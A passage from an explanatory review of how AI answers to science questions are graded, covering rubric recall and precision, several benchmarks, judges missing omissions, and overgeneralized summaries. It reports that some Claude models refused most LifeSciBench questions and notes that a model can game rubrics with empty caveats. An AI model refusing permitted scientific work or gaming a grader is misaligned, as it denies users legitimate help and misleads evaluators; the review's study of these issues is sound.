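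Even 59.5 may overstate the agreement between experts working independently, because the annotators had seen the same four answers before they finished their lists. The estimate is also rough, since each of the 10 correlations is based on only four answers. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even if one list is much stricter than the other.

Averaging over 100 questions makes a benchmark's ranking more reliable than the ranking on any one question, because annotators' individual odd choices partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't correct for a habit that most annotators share, such as leaving out costs.

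### Why recall favors saying everything

Adding text to an answer can raise its recall but can't lower it. A 5,000-word reply that included everything in a textbook chapter on solid-state batteries would probably score eight out of eight, even though it would be longer than most people asking the question would want to read.

One remedy is to measure precision as well, which is the share of the answer's own points that are on the list. Suppose that Answer A makes 20 separate points in its 600 words and Answer B makes eight in its 250. Five of each are on the list, so A has a precision of 5/20 and B has 5/8. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single figure called F1, which is low if either one is low:

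F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.63. But precision counts everything that isn't on the list as padding, even a useful point such as cost. Because the lists in ScholarQA-CS are so short, precision would penalize a lot of useful content.

Penalty criteria are more selective. The rubric's author assigns negative points to particular faults, such as claiming that a hard ceramic always blocks lithium, so harmless additions do not lower the score. This works only for faults the author anticipated.

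A length limit is simpler, and it forces the answerer to choose what to include. But it can also cause the omissions the test is supposed to measure, as the request for a concise answer may have done in the superconductivity study. Evaluators can instead adjust scores for length afterwards, as OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* does for the health benchmark HealthBench Professional.

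OpenAI graded answers on GeneBench-Pro, a biology benchmark, against known results rather than rubrics, partly because of the "verbosity effects found in standard rubric-based evaluation". A question about how a technology works can't be graded this way because it has no single result to check.

### A tool that cited nearly everything

The Spanish plume study shows the same problem in real answers. The human review divided its 102 articles into 18 that discuss the weather pattern substantively and 84 that mention it only in passing. The 18 can serve as a list of expected sources. Al Kalbani and colleagues counted how many of the 18 each tool cited in its synthesis, and recall, precision and F1 can be calculated from their counts.

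| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Substantial articles cited (of 18) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 7,480 | 79 | 18 | 100% | 23% | 0.37 |
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 16 | 89% | 39% | 0.54 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3,919 | 27 | 13 | 72% | 48% | 0.58 |

Claude Code ranks first on recall and last on F1. It found all 18 substantial articles, but it selected 79 of the 102 articles, and a random selection of that size would include about 14 of the 18. It therefore found only about four more than expected by chance, while NotebookLM and Codex each found over eight more. Precision is a harsh measure here, though, because an article that mentions the plume in passing may still describe a useful storm.

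The two experts ranked the three syntheses differently overall, and they also disagreed on "depth and breadth", the criterion closest to coverage. The human review's lead author gave Claude Code 4.3 out of 5 and Codex 3.0, while the independent storm researcher gave both 2.9. Across all 150 pairs of ratings, the experts gave the same score 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time.

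The prompt set no length limit, so Claude Code could write twice as much as the others. Each tool ran only once, and a second run might have cited a different number of articles.

Another weakness of counting sources is that an answer can cite an article but leave out the points in it. Claude Code cited every substantial article and still missed that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also tested directly whether the tools could distinguish substantial articles from passing mentions, by asking each tool to build a database of the 102 articles and label how each article used the term. All three labelled the 18 substantial articles correctly, but Claude Code also labelled 40% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.34 for Claude Code and 0.09, close to chance, for the other two. Codex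 mislabelled the most passing mentions but was the most selective in its citations, so labelling accuracy didn't predict how selectively a tool cited.

### Comparing the answer and the reference item by item

So far, a point has counted as covered if the answer mentions it. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) also requires what the answer says about the point to match what the expert said.

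The benchmark has 1,050 samples from 11 kinds of professional task. About a quarter come from chemistry, biology and materials science, where a model might have to describe a protein or explain how to synthesize a material. The rest include legal summaries and clinical notes. Every sample has a reference answer, usually written by a human expert, and every kind of task has a checklist of the information that a good answer should contain.

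One language model extracts the reference's content on each checklist item, and another does the same for the candidate answer. For each item, a model judge then checks whether the candidate's extract contains everything in the reference's, and whether the reverse is true.

Recall is the share of items on which the candidate contains everything in the reference. Precision is the share on which the reference contains everything in the candidate. Ruan and colleagues use "accuracy" for the share of items on which both conditions hold, so in their study accuracy measures agreement with the reference rather than truth.

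The manufacturing point from the battery example shows how strict this is. Suppose the reference includes the point that factories need electrolyte layers thinner than about 50 micrometres and uniform across metre-scale sheets.

| What the candidate says | Counts toward recall? | Counts toward precision? |
|---|---|---|
| The layers have to be thin | no | yes |
| They must be under 50 micrometres, uniform across metre-scale sheets, and made in very dry air | yes | no |
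| They must be at least 500 micrometres thick | no | no |

All three candidates address manufacturing, so each might earn the point on an ordinary checklist. Only the third is wrong. The first is correct but vague, and the second loses precision because it adds a detail that isn't in the reference, even if that detail is true.

Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best model had an average F1 of only 26.8%, yet the models produced content for more than 67% of the checklist items. The researchers see this gap as a risk because a response with something under every heading can look expert even when its content is wrong.

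That risk is real, but the gap doesn't measure how often it happens. Each comparison is all or nothing, so an answer with nine of the ten details in the reference gets the same recall for that item as an answer with none. Some mismatches must be errors, and others must be true statements that are vague or give different details. The average also covers all 11 kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about scientific explanations in particular. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

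### LifeSciBench: partial credit and pass rates

A benchmark can avoid some of these all-or-nothing judgments by dividing the expected content into much smaller pieces. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) uses 19,020 criteria for 750 life science tasks, about 25 per task. The 173 authors all had a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Their guidelines required each criterion to cover a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint that a grader could mark as satisfied or not from the response alone. Criteria can add or subtract points.

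In one published example, the model must analyze a map of gene activity in a slice of cervical tumor and recommend the "1–2 most promising targeted therapies". The published part of the rubric has 76 points. Recognizing that two of the four groups of cells are tumor is worth 10 points, and giving the right range for one molecule's prevalence in the tumor is worth 2.

The rubric also gives 3 points for each of five molecules that a drug could target, and 6 more for details about one of them. A response that follows the instruction and discusses only the two targets the rubric recommends would miss 15 of the 76 points. It could get them by listing all five candidates first. None of the published criteria for this task deducts points, so adding material can't lower a response's score.

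For each model, Liu, Ho and colleagues report the average share of points it earned (the score) and the share of tasks on which it earned at least 70% of the points (the pass rate).

| Model | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI made the benchmark and three of the five models. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but not about the difference between the two columns.

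The columns differ because a pass depends on how the points are spread across tasks. A model could score 0.60 by earning 60% of the points on every task, which would give it a pass rate of zero, or by earning full marks on 60% of tasks and nothing on the rest, which would give it a pass rate of 60%. On each of 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) attributes such results to a missed constraint, the wrong evidence, an incomplete calculation, or a failure to connect the reasoning to a useful decision.

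Kinds of task with similar average scores can also have different pass rates. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.712 on connecting laboratory findings to patients and 0.718 on communicating science, but its pass rates were 57.7% and 71.1%. There were only nine communication tasks, so the second pass rate could easily have been quite different. Still, the comparison shows that an average score is a poor guide to the number of satisfactory answers.

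Many LifeSciBench tasks also differ from questions that ask for an explanation. More than half come with files to analyze, such as images or gene sequences. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links, so its overall pass rate probably understates how well it would do on plain written questions.

Newer scores are hard to compare with these. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say whether these are average scores or pass rates, and a footnote refers to "LifeSciBench Gold v1", which may be a different set of tasks. Astra is less than three points ahead of GPT-Rosalind if these are average scores on the same tasks, but the improvement since June is very large if they are pass rates. OpenAI gave no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because those models refused most of the questions.

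Sol and Astra scored almost the same on LifeSciBench, although Astra did far better on another science benchmark in the same announcement, with 64.6% against Sol's 22.4%. The two benchmarks may test different skills. Or many LifeSciBench rubrics, like the one for the cervical tumor, may include points that a good, focused answer would leave out, which would keep even an excellent model well below 100%.

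Whether an answer passes also depends only on its total score, not on which points it lost. The last criterion in the tumor rubric gives 3 points for warning that checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, may not work well because the sample has no distinct group of immune cells. The question doesn't ask about these drugs, so an answerer has to think of the warning unprompted. An answer without it can still earn 73 of the 76 published points and pass. ScholarQA-CS has a similar weakness, since a must-have ingredient only counts double. If leaving out a point makes an answer misleading, a stricter rule would fail any answer that omits it, whatever its total.

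## Missing challenges, limitations and disagreement

Graders who fail answers for misleading omissions need a way to tell which omissions mislead. Omissions are most likely to mislead when they make a technology or finding look better than it is. Omission of challenges means leaving out known difficulties, limitations, contrary evidence or expert disagreement. The table separates four kinds of omission because a grader needs different knowledge to spot each.

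| What the answer omits | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A practical obstacle | It promises cars more range but doesn't mention that thin, uniform electrolyte layers are hard to make in a factory | A list of known difficulties |
| A limit on a finding's scope | It reports that a battery cell survived 1,000 charges but not that a laboratory clamp held it together (an invented case) | The original study |
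| Contrary evidence | It claims that a hard ceramic blocks lithium but ignores the microscope images of lithium cracking one | The wider literature |
| Open disagreement | It gives one explanation of superconductivity in cuprates as settled | Knowledge of how experts divide |

The kinds can overlap. Lithium's ability to crack a ceramic is contrary evidence for a theorist and a practical obstacle for a battery maker.

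An ordinary coverage score can hide missing challenges of all four kinds. The two battery answers have the same coverage, although Answer A names no challenges. When explanations and challenges are scored separately, A gets 5/5 and 0/3, and B gets 3/5 and 2/3. A is more useful to a reader who wants to know how the battery works, and B to one deciding whether to wait for it before buying a car. Even the separate challenge score covers only practical obstacles, because the list contains no challenges of the other kinds.

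### When leaving a challenge out is right

A reasonable test for an omission is whether the missing point would change the answer to the question asked. Factory costs, for example, don't affect the answer to which way lithium ions travel during charging. The battery question is about how the technology might improve cars, so the obstacles are relevant even though they aren't mentioned in the question. The superconductivity question about a quantum critical point was limited to supporting evidence, so a physicist who lists only that evidence has answered it.

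Models seem to do badly on the hard cases, where a question expects something without stating it. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of systems that search the web and write reports, implicit reasoning and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of all failures, so unstated expectations alone must account for less.

### Why omissions go unnoticed

Readers can doubt a false sentence and look it up, but they can spot an omission only if they already know what belongs in the answer, and people seldom wonder whether something is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants full information about a hypothetical situation and others about half of it. Those given half tended to assume that they had enough to understand the situation.

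A grader can miss omissions even when it has the full source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some and added or altered a fact in others. Eight versions of a model judge, all using one GPT-family model with reasoning switched off, then checked the notes against the transcripts. They scored the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and 50% is chance. Telling the judge to look for missing information too mainly made it flag all notes more often. With that instruction, the versions that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions and 32% of perfect ones.

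Doctors may be no worse at catching omissions than at catching other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, about the same share as for other errors.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that language models do poorly at spotting removed text, but much better when a placeholder marks the gap. Models also tend to overlook lost qualifiers. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), models that checked claims against a scientific paper often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

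### Summaries broader than their sources

Limits on scope are the easiest kind of omission to measure, because researchers can compare a summary with the original study. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) made this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models, four of them older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and six of them newer ones tested in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles.

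In one of the original studies, two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide were better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

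Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text's conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense, when the past tense would have tied it to the people studied
- turned a finding into a recommendation

Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know the source of the summaries, recoded 100 texts, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% had a generalized conclusion. The table gives the figures for summaries of those abstracts by the six models that received all three prompts.

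| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstract summaries, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

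The comparison with human writers used the full medical articles, which experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds, described as "nearly five times" in the paper's abstract. But an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in frequency. On the medical abstracts, for example, ChatGPT-4o's 65% is 3.25 times the original 20%, while the odds (65 to 35, against 20 to 80) are 7.4 times as high. The 4.85 figure also pools models that differed widely. In the paper's regression, the odds ratio against the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

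Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. This overgeneralized the result, because the comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries and included no Llama model.

The coding treats mild and serious changes alike. For the older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that changed a result from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt, so the measure is close to a test of tense. One published example only changes "did not" to "does not" in a finding that coffee did not cause significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, yet it counts as much as the dulaglutide summary.

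It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion. Given the plain request, the four older models produced generalized conclusions in between 83 and 91 of each model's summaries of these abstracts, so almost all of the increase came from the medical abstracts. Physicists and materials scientists normally write sentences like "the ceramic conducts lithium ions", and a summary that repeats such a sentence loses no information.

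Still, the dulaglutide case is a loss of information, and the models differed enough to show that it is avoidable. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training plays a part, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models also overestimate the credibility of broad scientific claims.

### A year of press summaries

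SciPak, the press team at *Science*, studied the same problem from the science writer's perspective. For a year from about December 2023, the team gave ChatGPT Plus about 64 papers that its writers had already summarized for reporters. It used three prompts for each paper: one for a general summary, one for a more precise but accessible summary, and one modeled on the team's own template. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* reports the team's conclusion, published in September 2025, that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

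The writer of each human summary rated ChatGPT's versions from one to five on whether they were compelling and whether they could go out with the team's own work. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, told Fogarty in *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the average scores were all between two and three. Eisenstadt said that ChatGPT could restate a study but did not explain how the study related to other research. It did better on review articles, which already include that context.

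ChatGPT also repeatedly confused correlation with causation. One paper found that a higher body mass index in childhood was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia, and that the association disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". The headline omits that the association disappeared in adulthood and makes a causal claim that the study could not support. Eisenstadt doubted that an editor who had not read the paper would notice these errors.

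The graders knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, at a time when people were asking whether such tools would replace them. Eisenstadt defended this choice of graders in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, arguing that only someone who knows the paper will notice that a summary has left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to use graders who have read the paper, but they need not have written the competing summary. The ratings also didn't count omissions, so the test gives examples of missing limitations but can't show how often they were missing. It used no reasoning models, and the prompts stayed almost unchanged throughout.

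### Can a model map a disagreement?

To grade how an answer handles open disagreement, a grader has to know how experts are divided. Cheng and colleagues looked for such divisions by having GPT-5 mini score superconductivity papers from 0 to 5 on their support for each of nine mechanisms. They started with about 180,000 papers published between 1950 and 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts merged the groups into the nine mechanisms. Experts also chose 25 examples to guide the model's scoring.

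The papers that supported any mechanism supported 1.79 on average, so the field does not split neatly into nine camps. The scores also follow the field's history. The view that electrons pair through crystal vibrations dominated until physicists discovered cuprates, and then many rival explanations gained ground. An answer that presented one mechanism for cuprates as settled would conflict with this map.

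The map's scores run from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"), so they cannot show that a paper argues against a mechanism. The method also cannot distinguish citations that endorse a paper from those that attack it. The results also depend on how papers are weighted. When Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques, the measured support in cuprates increased for a mechanism based on ripples in electron density.

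No answer key exists for checking any of this, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even they would find it hard to agree completely. Someone writing a rubric could use such a map as a reminder to include a rival view, but not to decide how much space that view deserves. The study also did not test whether a model would mention rival views when answering an ordinary question.

### Making omissions cost marks

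The simplest remedy is to name specific challenges in the rubric. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to derive about 21,000 questions and 160,000 rubric items from survey articles in 75 fields. One item asks whether the answer addresses the limitations of CTC, a bowel scan, in detecting small polyps. The best system tested, Perplexity's deep research tool, fully covered 48% of the limitation items and 56% of items in no special category.

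The gap is modest, and the 250-word target left answers little room. The 48% is also probably too high. On a sample that experts also graded, the model judge marked items as completely covered 26% of the time, compared with 12% for the experts.

The greater difficulty is that limitation items carry little weight. They make up 2.7% of the total, or about one for every five questions, so a system that never mentioned a limitation would lose only about three points out of 100. Yifei and colleagues identified these items by keywords, so other items may test challenges in different words, but a separate score for challenges would make the omission much easier to detect.

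Model judges also find omissions more reliably when they have named items to check. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of intact notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, but with a rubric written by experts, the judge at least doesn't have to decide what to look for.

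Penalty criteria also work well when an omission leads to an overstatement. Omissions that don't are harder to penalize. To apply a criterion such as "recommends the technology without naming any obstacle", the grader still has to search the answer for obstacles and find none, so the criterion works best alongside a list of possible obstacles.

Graders can also score balance separately, as in the superconductivity study. For debate questions, *DeepTRACE* (2025) classifies an answer as one-sided if it lacks either statements in favor or statements against, and as overconfident if it is one-sided and also has the highest confidence score, five. This test is easy to apply, but an answer with ten strong arguments and one weak objection would not count as one-sided. Equal treatment can also mislead when the evidence strongly favors one side. An expert grader can instead judge whether the answer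 gives each side space in proportion to its evidence.

### Specific caveats and empty ones

A model can exploit all these remedies by ending every answer with a remark that challenges remain and more research is needed, which a lenient grader will accept. A rubric item that reads "mentions limitations" is vulnerable to this, but an item that names the limitation is less vulnerable, because a caveat then earns credit only if it is specific and true.

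| Caveat in an answer about solid-state batteries | Specific? | True? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant challenges remain before widespread adoption" | no | yes | none |
| "Lithium can penetrate a hard ceramic and short-circuit the cell" | yes | yes | full |
| "Solid electrolytes conduct ions only above 500 °C" | yes | no | none, and a penalty |

A quick way to check whether a sentence is specific is to see if it would fit in an answer on another topic. The first caveat would fit just as well in an answer about fusion power or gene therapy.

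Hedging words don't replace a stated limitation. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralized conclusions often contained "suggests" or "may". In one trial, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing clots, but it left out the 90-day limit.

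Caveats don't seem to reduce news coverage, though writers might also worry that they put readers off. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, human press officers included a caveat in only 14% of the releases that made causal claims from correlational research, but 63% of the releases with a caveat led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without. Better studies may simply have come with more careful releases, but a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, also found no loss of coverage when researchers suggested adding caveats. About 20% of news stories included a statement on whether the study could show cause and effect when the press release included one, and almost none did otherwise.

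## Depth and readability

On most checklists, a bare mention of a point earns as much credit as an explanation, so an answer can get full marks for coverage (the number of expected points it makes) and still teach the reader very little. Depth is how far an answer goes beyond naming each point to explain its mechanism (why it happens), quantity (how much) and conditions (when it holds).

Take the second expected point in the constructed battery example, which is that lithium ions travel through the solid and that a thinner layer resists them less. An answer could make it at three depths:

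| Depth | What the answer says |
|---|---|
| Named | Lithium ions cross the solid electrolyte, and a thinner layer resists them less. |
| Explained by mechanism | Ions hop from site to site through the solid, and pushing them across uses up some of the battery's voltage. The loss grows with the distance, so a thin layer wastes less energy. |
| Explained with quantities and conditions | In a material that conducts 1 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature, a 50-micrometre layer loses 25 millivolts at a current of 5 milliamps per square centimetre. A 500-micrometre layer loses 250 millivolts, about 6% of a 4-volt cell's output. Losses rise in the cold, when ions move more slowly, and the surfaces where the solid meets the electrodes add more. |

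The figures in the last row are the current multiplied by the thickness and divided by the conductivity. All three versions would get the same mark for coverage. Someone deciding whether to buy a car may need only the mechanism, but an engineer choosing a thickness needs the numbers.

Deeper explanations usually take more words, but extra words don't necessarily add depth. For example, an answer might say that thin electrolyte layers are a crucial area of research, and that scientists around the world are exploring innovative ways of making them, with potentially major benefits for future batteries. That answer is more than twice as long as the first version in the table and explains less.

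### Rubrics that mix depth with breadth

Many rubrics don't score depth separately. One model judge in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) gives a single score from 0 to 4 for "explanatory depth", defined as thoroughness, examples, step-by-step reasoning, context and educational value. An answer with many examples and a lot of background could score well without explaining why anything happens. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses rubrics to train models, puts reasoning, completeness and clarity in one class of criteria worth 3 or 4 points each, and "extra depth" in an optional class worth 1 or 2.

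Suppose a marker checks two answers about batteries for eight expected points. The marker gives each point 0 if it is absent, 1 if the answer only names it, 2 if the answer explains the mechanism, and 3 if the answer also gives quantities and conditions. Answer C names all eight points in one sentence each. Answer D omits three points, explains the mechanism for four, and gives the mechanism, quantities and conditions for one.

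| | Coverage | Average depth of the points made | Total depth, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 8/8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Answer D | 5/8 | 2.2 | 11 |

C has better coverage, and D has more depth. D also comes out ahead on the total, but the total combines the two qualities, so a study should report the first two columns separately.

Some rubric designers have tried to stop shallow lists from scoring well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking whether a poor answer could easily get full marks, which can happen when most of the points are for adding tips, examples or sections. Some of the criteria that Yifei and colleagues generated for ResearchQA require an answer to explore a topic in detail, not just mention it. The model judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has to distinguish superficial mention from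 partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment, and must not reward length or the number of examples. These instructions help, but two graders could easily disagree about whether a treatment is adequate or strong. It is easier to check whether an answer gives a mechanism or a number.

Length is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six model judges, probably because they usually met more of the rubric's criteria. But answers of about 230 characters from one model averaged almost the same score as answers of about 520 characters from another (0.875 and 0.868). All these answers were very short, and the scores reflect which criteria an answer met, so they are weak evidence of depth.

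### Seventy questions about growing thin films

The benchmark on atomic layer deposition (ALD), a method of growing very thin films, comes closer to measuring depth because its graders rated how specific each answer was. In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to write questions that a researcher unfamiliar with a process might ask an AI assistant. Of the 70 questions, 22 asked how to grow or etch a material, 16 asked for details of particular processes, 27 were general and 5 were about applications. The questions range from "Who invented ALD?" to how much magnesium oxide each cycle deposits with particular chemicals at 200 °C.

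GPT-4o answered each question in a separate session, without web search or special instructions. Seven of the paper's eight authors each chose which answers to review and rated them from 1 to 5, producing 236 reviews.

| Criterion | What a 1 means | What a 5 means | Average | Questions with at least one rating of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | very low quality | excellent | 3.7 | 36% |
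| Specificity | too broad | targeted | 3.6 | 41% |
| Relevance | irrelevant fluff | relevant answer | 3.7 | 40% |
| Accuracy | all made up | all correct | 3.9 | 26% |

The experts' comments explain the lower specificity ratings. For the growth of zinc oxide from two common chemicals, the experts expected a precise value, but GPT-4o gave a range that was correct but too broad to be useful. GPT-4o also tended to list the chemicals for a process as if they were interchangeable, although some combinations don't react and others grow the film at a different rate. In terms of the three depths, these answers lacked quantities and conditions.

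The experts also rated each question for difficulty and specificity. The published counts appear to have swapped labels, and one number seems to be a misprint, but the averages and significance tests make the intended figures fairly clear. GPT-4o earned a 4 or 5 for quality in 63% of reviews of easier questions and 48% of reviews of hard ones. For relevance, the figures were 62% and 45%. Accuracy depended on specificity, with 78% of reviews giving a 4 or 5 on less specific questions and 61% on more specific ones.

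Each of these three differences was statistically significant on its own, with p-values of 0.033, 0.016 and 0.007. But Yanguas-Gil and colleagues ran eight such tests, and a strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The tests also treat every review as independent, although the same experts and questions recur. The evidence that GPT-4o did worse on hard and specific questions is therefore only suggestive. There was no clear sign that its answers became less specific on such questions.

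Newer models do better on a related task, choosing the right chemicals to grow a requested material. Yanguas-Gil's August 2026 review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, reports scores of 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for OpenAI's o3, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model can choose the right chemicals without being able to explain the choice, so these scores can't show how much deeper newer models' written answers would be.

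### When human analyses beat a model pipeline

*Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared human explanations with those from a system called Gauntlet, which was tested on 20 recent conference papers about computer hardware design. Gauntlet runs Claude Opus 4.5 as five separate reviewers, including one each for the paper's mechanism, experiments and simulations. A final step combines the five reviews and shows where they disagree.

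Ten graduate students each analyzed two of the papers without help from language models. They had a week per paper and wrote roughly a paragraph on each of four questions: how the design works, the key insight, the weaknesses of the evaluation and the hidden assumptions. The students then compared human and Gauntlet analyses of papers they hadn't analyzed, with a senior researcher filling some gaps. They preferred Gauntlet's analysis in 15 of the 20 comparisons and the human's in four, with one tie.

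| Criterion, scored from 1 to 5 | Human | Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic accuracy | 3.80 | 4.60 |
| Insight depth (the less obvious reason a design works) | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| Critical rigor (specific, real weaknesses) | 3.65 | 4.75 |
| Calibration (suitable confidence) | 4.25 | 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 3.65 | 4.60 |
| Total, out of 25 | 19.15 | 23.05 |

Gauntlet's lead was most reliable on critical rigor, because it named missing comparisons and untested conditions, while the students' criticisms were often generic. The difference in calibration was too small to show which was better.

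The judges knew which analysis was Gauntlet's. The researchers abandoned blinding after a pilot showed that its uniformity and completeness made it recognizable even when they tried to disguise the style. Judges were required to read only the abstract and introduction of each paper, which is enough to tell whether an explanation is coherent but often not whether it is right. The scores therefore measure how good the analyses seemed to trained readers, most of whom were students.

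The four human wins are more informative than the overall score. In one, Gauntlet confidently misinterpreted the paper's main contribution. The judge still gave it 22 points to the human's 17, but clearly preferred the human analysis because one serious mistake had destroyed their trust in the rest of Gauntlet's. The judge noticed the mistake only because they knew the subject well, so other judges may have missed similar ones.

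In two more cases, the human analysis explained the mechanism better. Gauntlet's account of one paper relied on undefined shorthand and references to figures, and its account of the other was only a high-level summary. For the second paper, the student went through every policy in the design and recalculated the reported numbers. The totals were close, at 24 to 23 and 22 to 21.

The fourth human win was due to focus. Gauntlet listed many weaknesses but gave trivial ones the same prominence as an unvalidated simulator, which could undermine the paper's results. Similarly, in the tied case, Gauntlet described the hardware in detail but skipped the software, so it couldn't explain why the whole system was faster.

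Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that humans won on trust and usefulness, not depth. The confident mistake and the unfocused list fit that conclusion. But the student's analysis was deeper, in the sense used here, where the student rebuilt the mechanism and Gauntlet gave only a high-level summary. A single depth score would hide the fact that Gauntlet can criticize a paper in depth while explaining only superficially how the design works.

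### Readability for a named reader

Readability is how easily a named audience can follow and understand an answer. Undefined shorthand, for example, makes an answer hard to read only for people who don't know the shorthand. In *Why Does the Writing in a Health Care Quality Report Matter?*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly defines clear information as information that its audience can understand. If a rubric requires an answer to be "clear" but doesn't name the audience, each grader has to imagine a reader.

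In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) examined why people had judged 90 model-written explanations suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. People cited vocabulary most often. They often mentioned examples and analogies when they chose elementary school, and they chose the higher levels partly because of when students normally learn the topic.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) includes medical scoring code that infers the intended audience by searching the question for phrases such as "explain simply" or "as a nurse". It also counts "what is" as a sign of a lay reader, although a doctor might well begin a question that way. The code then gives up to four points for "readability / appropriate technical depth", so a low score could mean that the answer was too hard to read or that it was too shallow.

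### What the Flesch formula measures

Researchers often avoid the question of audience by using a formula. In *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a 2026 review, all 31 studies used at least one readability formula and 18 used Flesch Reading Ease. Its formula is:

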